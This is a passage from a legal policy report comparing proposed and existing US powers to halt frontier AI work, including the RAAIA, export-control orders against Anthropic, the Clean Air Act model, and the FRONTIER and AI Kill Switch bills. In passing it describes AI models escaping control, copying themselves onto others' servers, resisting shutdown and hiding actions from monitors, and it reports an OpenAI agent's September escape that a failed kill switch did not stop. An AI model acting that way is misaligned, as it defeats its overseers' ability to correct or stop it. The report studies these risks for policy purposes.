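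The comparison is imperfect because the supply-chain statutes concern what the government and its contractors buy, whereas an emergency order could close a company's entire business. The RAAIA's powers are also meant for restraining AI, while Hegseth wanted Anthropic to restrain its models less. Even so, the threat of a halt would give officials strong leverage, and the power to seize weights could give them even more. Anthropic's restrictions on the military version of Claude existed only in a contract, which the company had no technical means to enforce. If the act allowed officials to run the models they seized, they would not need a contract. Neither Chilson nor Mowshowitz mentions a rule against this, and one should be added.

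A supporter of the bill could reply that the government did all this to Anthropic under existing law, so rejecting the RAAIA would not have protected the company. That is true, but a government willing to misuse a procurement law might also misuse a power to halt training, and the damage would be greater.

### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and US courts rarely allow one. Mowshowitz replied that Cato could be relied on to say such things, and wished critics would put probabilities on their legal claims. His reply does not address the legal objection. Cato also objects to more than safety bills, and it later joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s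 *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic.

Anthropic's free speech claim differed from Duffield's, however, because it alleged retaliation. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that a company alleging retaliation must show that its protected expression was a substantial or motivating factor in the harm it suffered. Duffield's claim would apply even if officials had good motives, because it depends on what they forbid.

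His argument fits best when the government stops a developer from releasing a model, especially one whose weights anyone could download. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that the source code of an encryption program was expression, and that requiring its author to get an export license before publishing it was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the precedent is weak. Weights are also harder to describe as expression than source code, because programmers read code to learn how something works, while hardly anyone can read billions of learned numbers.

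Even if weights are speech, the government might win if a model were dangerous enough. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon is closer to the bomb article than to the Pentagon Papers. The government would have a harder time defending an order against a model that was merely at the frontier and poorly understood.

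The free-speech argument is weakest against an order to halt training. A training run is a computation on a company's own machines, with no audience, and officials might stop it because the model had broken into other computers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution took place, because the state was acting against the prostitution and not the books. A developer could reply that training is a necessary step toward speech, and that a government that may not ban a newspaper may not confiscate its printing press either. That reply would be strong if officials halted a run because they disliked the opinions the model was likely to express, but weak if they halted it because the model was copying itself onto other people's servers.

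The free speech objection to seizing weights is stronger if the developer planned to publish them, because taking every copy would prevent publication as surely as a ban would. The Supreme Court ruled against Kansas in 1964 after officials seized hundreds of allegedly obscene books without first holding a hearing at which the seller could contest the seizure. If the developer meant to keep the weights private, the better objections concern property and the right to a hearing.

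Duffield attacked the bill as a *system* of prior restraint, which describes the permits better than the emergency powers. A developer of a high-concern model would need official approval before every release, whether or not anyone had found a specific danger, while an emergency order would at least respond to a claimed threat. A court might therefore strike down the deployment permits and uphold a narrow emergency halt. A general moratorium on releases, which would cover models that nobody had linked to the threat, would be much harder to defend in court.

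### Powers that might fail when needed

Jules Robins worried less about abuse. Robins would be "thrilled" to see something like the bill pass, but thought it relied heavily on top officials "very much embracing the spirit of the assignment." Like Chilson's objection, this concern depends on who holds the office. An overzealous Administrator could shut down harmless work, while an indifferent one could let a dangerous training run continue, because the emergency powers, as Mowshowitz describes them, permit action but do not require it.

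The bill tries to guard against inaction by giving the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest legal standing to challenge an Administrator who is not cautious enough. Robins approved of this provision but complained that confidentiality rules could hinder the deputy. A lawsuit would also be a slow way to start an emergency halt. Warning signs set in advance, as Gladstone proposed, would help more, because an Administrator who ignored one would have to explain the decision to Congress and the public.

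Robins' technical objection was that a developer might train a frontier model by spreading the work over many ordinary computers instead of gathering a large stock of specialized chips. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, spread its work over volunteers' idle home computers in the same way. The RAAIA's registry covers high-performance hardware, so officials could not use it to locate such a run. A moratorium would still make the run illegal, but officers would have no data center to enter.

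Mowshowitz agreed that this could happen eventually and said that "all our options get worse" if it does. He expected spread-out training to remain inefficient and hard to scale to dangerous models for a while. If he is right, the emergency powers would work for a limited period, against the large companies that are easiest to find. That supports passing the powers early, if they are worth having, but gives little support for making them permanent.

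Other countries are a more immediate gap. The commenter on Mowshowitz's article who found no plan for diplomacy in the bill also complained that it treats America as the only place with "real computers." The commenter compared it to restrictions on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, and argued that a ban in one country moves the work to another. The commenter reasoned that only global coordination would help if AI could cause human extinction, and that the United States probably had no need for FAISA if it could not. Another commenter replied that many countries would follow America's example.

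The first commenter's dilemma leaves out the cases where a domestic halt would be most useful. If an American company's model is attacking hospital networks from servers in Virginia, an order to shut down those servers would help regardless of what foreign laboratories are doing. The objection is much stronger against a general moratorium on a dangerous technique. Foreign developers could keep using it while American ones had to stop, and after two months or a year the danger might be just as great.

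## Existing law and later bills compared

In 2024 Mowshowitz argued that the government could already shut down a dangerous AI project in practice, so Congress might as well write rules for doing it. The Trump administration tested part of that claim in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a statute written for this purpose. A month later, members of Congress introduced two bills with narrower emergency powers than the RAAIA's.

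### What the older statutes allow

Lawyers usually start with three laws when they ask what a President could do about a dangerous model without new legislation. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), covers all three. Ball and Frazier (2026) returned to them in *Kicking the Tires*, when the administration was considering mandatory vetting of new models.

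The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the President direct private industry in the interest of "national defense," a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. Under Title I, the President can require companies to prioritize certain contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI describes two ways to use these powers to slow AI development. Officials could direct scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions, or they could order a company that failed the conditions to prioritize other work over a dangerous model. The second would come close to a halt order against one developer. LawAI considers either use unlikely and "unprecedentedly aggressive." No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the priority power to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict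 production.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act can be used to restrict an industry. When President Biden used its information-gathering provisions in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models, critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction. LawAI's memo calls that argument legally dubious. Ball and Frazier emphasize that the act was originally meant to compel production, and they doubt that it supports even mandatory testing. Secretary Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 was closer to that purpose, because he wanted to make the company supply its models. Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded. The act is also temporary. The version LawAI described was due to expire in September 2025,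 but Hegseth evidently thought he could still use it five months later.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, the President can block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, but the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. A President could use the Act to stop an American developer from selling a model overseas. It is poorly suited to stopping a model that has started to copy itself while an American company is training it in Texas. The Act also exempts "informational materials," which might include a model's output or even its weights.

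Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to the RAAIA's power over hardware. In a war or national emergency, the President can close or take over devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. LawAI thinks this definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI, but calls using it this way "completely unprecedented" and doubts that courts would accept it. Ball and Frazier consider it a stretch to read either this law or the sanctions law as grounds for compulsory vetting.

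A President might also act without a statute. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A court might tolerate a short order to stop an attack in progress, but the precedent weighs against a President who wants to take over data centers or close an industry.

### The June 2026 shutdown

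In June the administration used export controls rather than any of these laws, so the shutdown did not result from White House pressure alone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days.

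By the government's account, it tried pressure before issuing a legal order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays a statement by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and the order followed. If so, the order succeeded where the request had failed. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

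The order's legal basis was plausible but weak. Commerce can immediately impose a license requirement on a company by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, but applied to foreigners of every nationality.

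The larger question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights never leave the company's servers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already applied. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules treat the two differently. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over the order on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted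 the controls a week later.

Export law lets a President take a deployed model away from its users within hours, because every large developer has foreign customers. It is much less useful against a training run, which a developer could continue with American staff. It is also little use against a model whose weights are already public, because the rules generally exempt published software. Each export-control letter goes to one company, so an industry-wide halt would take many letters.

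OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is a better example of influence without an order. An executive order of 2 June had created a system for the government to review models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the order called the system voluntary and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and officials approved a broad launch in July. The think tank reasonably infers that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

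Both episodes support Mowshowitz's claim that a government will find a way to act even if Congress has not provided one. The improvised process also lacked most of the limits that a statute could impose. Commerce did not explain its evidence in the letter. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but complained that the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

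### Sixty days under the Clean Air Act

Congress has written emergency shutdown powers for other industries. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7603, covers pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is supposed to ask a federal court to restrain the polluter. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA's administrator can issue an order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. If the agency sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the judge allows. Before 1990, the agency had only 24 hours to sue.

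The EPA used this power in May 2021 to close the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil onto nearby homes. The government filed its lawsuit on 12 July, just before the order would have lapsed.

The EPA can act alone under the Clean Air Act for sixty days, almost the same as the two months that Green-Lowe gave for the RAAIA's Administrator. To get more time, the EPA must persuade a judge, while the Administrator would need only the approval of the President who appointed them. The EPA must also try to confirm its information before it acts, and neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson describes a similar duty in the RAAIA. The Clean Air Act covers combinations of polluters, so one order could apply to several plants, but each would have to be contributing to the danger, while a general moratorium would also cover developers who were not.

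An AI emergency may be harder for a judge to evaluate than a pollution emergency. Inspectors can measure a refinery's emissions, and judges can consult decades of pollution cases. A judge asked to extend an AI halt might have to assess secret test results with no accepted standard for interpreting them. That difficulty could justify a longer first order, but it hardly justifies leaving judges out.

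### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The first of the later bills was CAIP's own revision, the RAIA, which bases permits on independent private audits. It reportedly also compensates innocent parties harmed by an emergency order, although CAIP's page introducing the bill does not mention this.

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed either. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

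Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the more detailed of the two. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

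The Secretary would begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, a point the accounts of the RAAIA leave open.

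The FRONTIER Act is looser than the RAAIA in one respect, because the Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days without limit, as long as each renewal rests on a new finding. Three renewals would extend a halt past a year, the point at which the RAAIA requires a vote in Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, and the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

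Another clause lets federal officials, including the President, restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable. This is a good answer to Mowshowitz's worry about emergency rule under another name, but an administration might avoid the clause by giving a different reason. For example, the June letter to Anthropic cited military-intelligence uses, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

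The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a lower threshold of harm, but the harm or malfunction must already have occurred. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after a model's unintended conduct killed ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary could also act if a model resisted shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary could order the company to cut off users or shut the model down. The bill does not list stopping a training run as an option, but its wording leaves room for other proportionate steps.

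The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one, so the company would carry the whole burden of ending it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

The Kill Switch Act's best feature is that it would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their models down. OpenAI's failed kill switch in September shows why this matters. Officials would also check that companies had obeyed an order. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time for stopping an out-of-control model. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for most incidents.

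OpenAI's September escape also shows how much the two triggers differ. The Kill Switch Act might have applied, because the agent had arguably pursued an unintended goal outside a test. The FRONTIER Act probably would not have applied unless officials had evidence that the same model could soon cause a disaster.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the courts the largest role. Although it describes government acting "through the courts," a senior official could order a halt that took effect immediately, without a judge's prior approval. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The Clean Air Act has the same design but a much longer time limit.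 The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

| | RAAIA | Clean Air Act, section 303 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Administrator alone, or after a presidential declaration | EPA administrator | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Senior officials named in the statute |
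| Trigger | AI-related national security risk for a declaration; a lower trigger for the Administrator | Imminent and substantial endangerment | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who is covered | All frontier developers | Any polluter contributing to the danger | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from models that cost over $100 million in computing | Developers of models at or above 10^26 operations that spend at least $100 million a year on training |
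| Measures | Suspension, precautions, seizure of weights, limits on hardware, general moratorium, catch-all | Stopping emissions and other necessary steps | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Cutting off users, shutdown, other proportionate steps | Halt, specific mitigations, recall of a deployed model |
| Duration | Two months alone (Green-Lowe) or six (Chilson); one year under a declaration | 60 days, longer if the agency sues | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit stated | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court |
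| Court review | No special procedure described | Government must sue to extend | Developer may sue after a final order | Developer may petition the D.C. Circuit | Government must ask a court to extend |
| Compensation | None described | None in the section | None in the section | None | None |
| Penalties for defiance | 10 to 25 years in prison | Daily civil fines; up to 5 years in prison | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | Up to $20 million a day | Not specified |

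### What recurs and what does not

Both bills and the blueprint include the power to stop a named company's model and some power to require safety measures short of a halt. These were the mildest powers on the RAAIA's list. The overlap is not evidence that the RAAIA influenced the bills or the blueprint, since neither bill credits CAIP and ARI's acknowledgments name only its own staff.

The FRONTIER Act drops the general moratorium. Each order would have to identify a developer and a model, and the Secretary would need evidence about that model. Officials could still halt several companies, but only by making a finding against each. If the danger came from a technique that many developers shared, any developer that officials missed could carry on.

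Neither the blueprint nor the emergency provisions of either bill would let officials seize model weights or hardware, or send guards to take over a building. The Kill Switch Act requires a company under an order to preserve its model weights so that investigators can examine them. Both bills rely on fines, and the FRONTIER Act adds court injunctions and prison sentences. Its maximum sentence is ten years, which is the minimum under the RAAIA for defying an emergency order. The bills' enforcement measures are probably enough for a large company with assets to lose, but they would do less against a developer who had decided to ignore the law, or a model running on machines that its developer no longer controlled.

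Compensation is less pressing without seizure, but it still matters. The Fifth Amendment requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, which would probably include seizing and using a company's chips. A developer forced to stop work for a few months would have a weak claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The Constitution also might not require payment to a company whose model weights officials destroyed in an emergency. In 1952 the Court refused compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had blown up to keep them from the Japanese. If Congress wants to compensate blameless companies for false alarms, it will probably have to say so in the statute.

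The new bills do more than the RAAIA to address an official's failure to act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, and an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could still decline to issue an order, but could not easily claim to be unaware of the risk. The requirement covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller laboratory could build a dangerous model without an assessor.

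The FRONTIER Act also reverses the RAAIA's one-way ratchet by letting officials raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a model below the threshold could become as dangerous as today's largest, and the Secretary would have no power under section 8 to stop it. ARI's blueprint handles this better by having the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.
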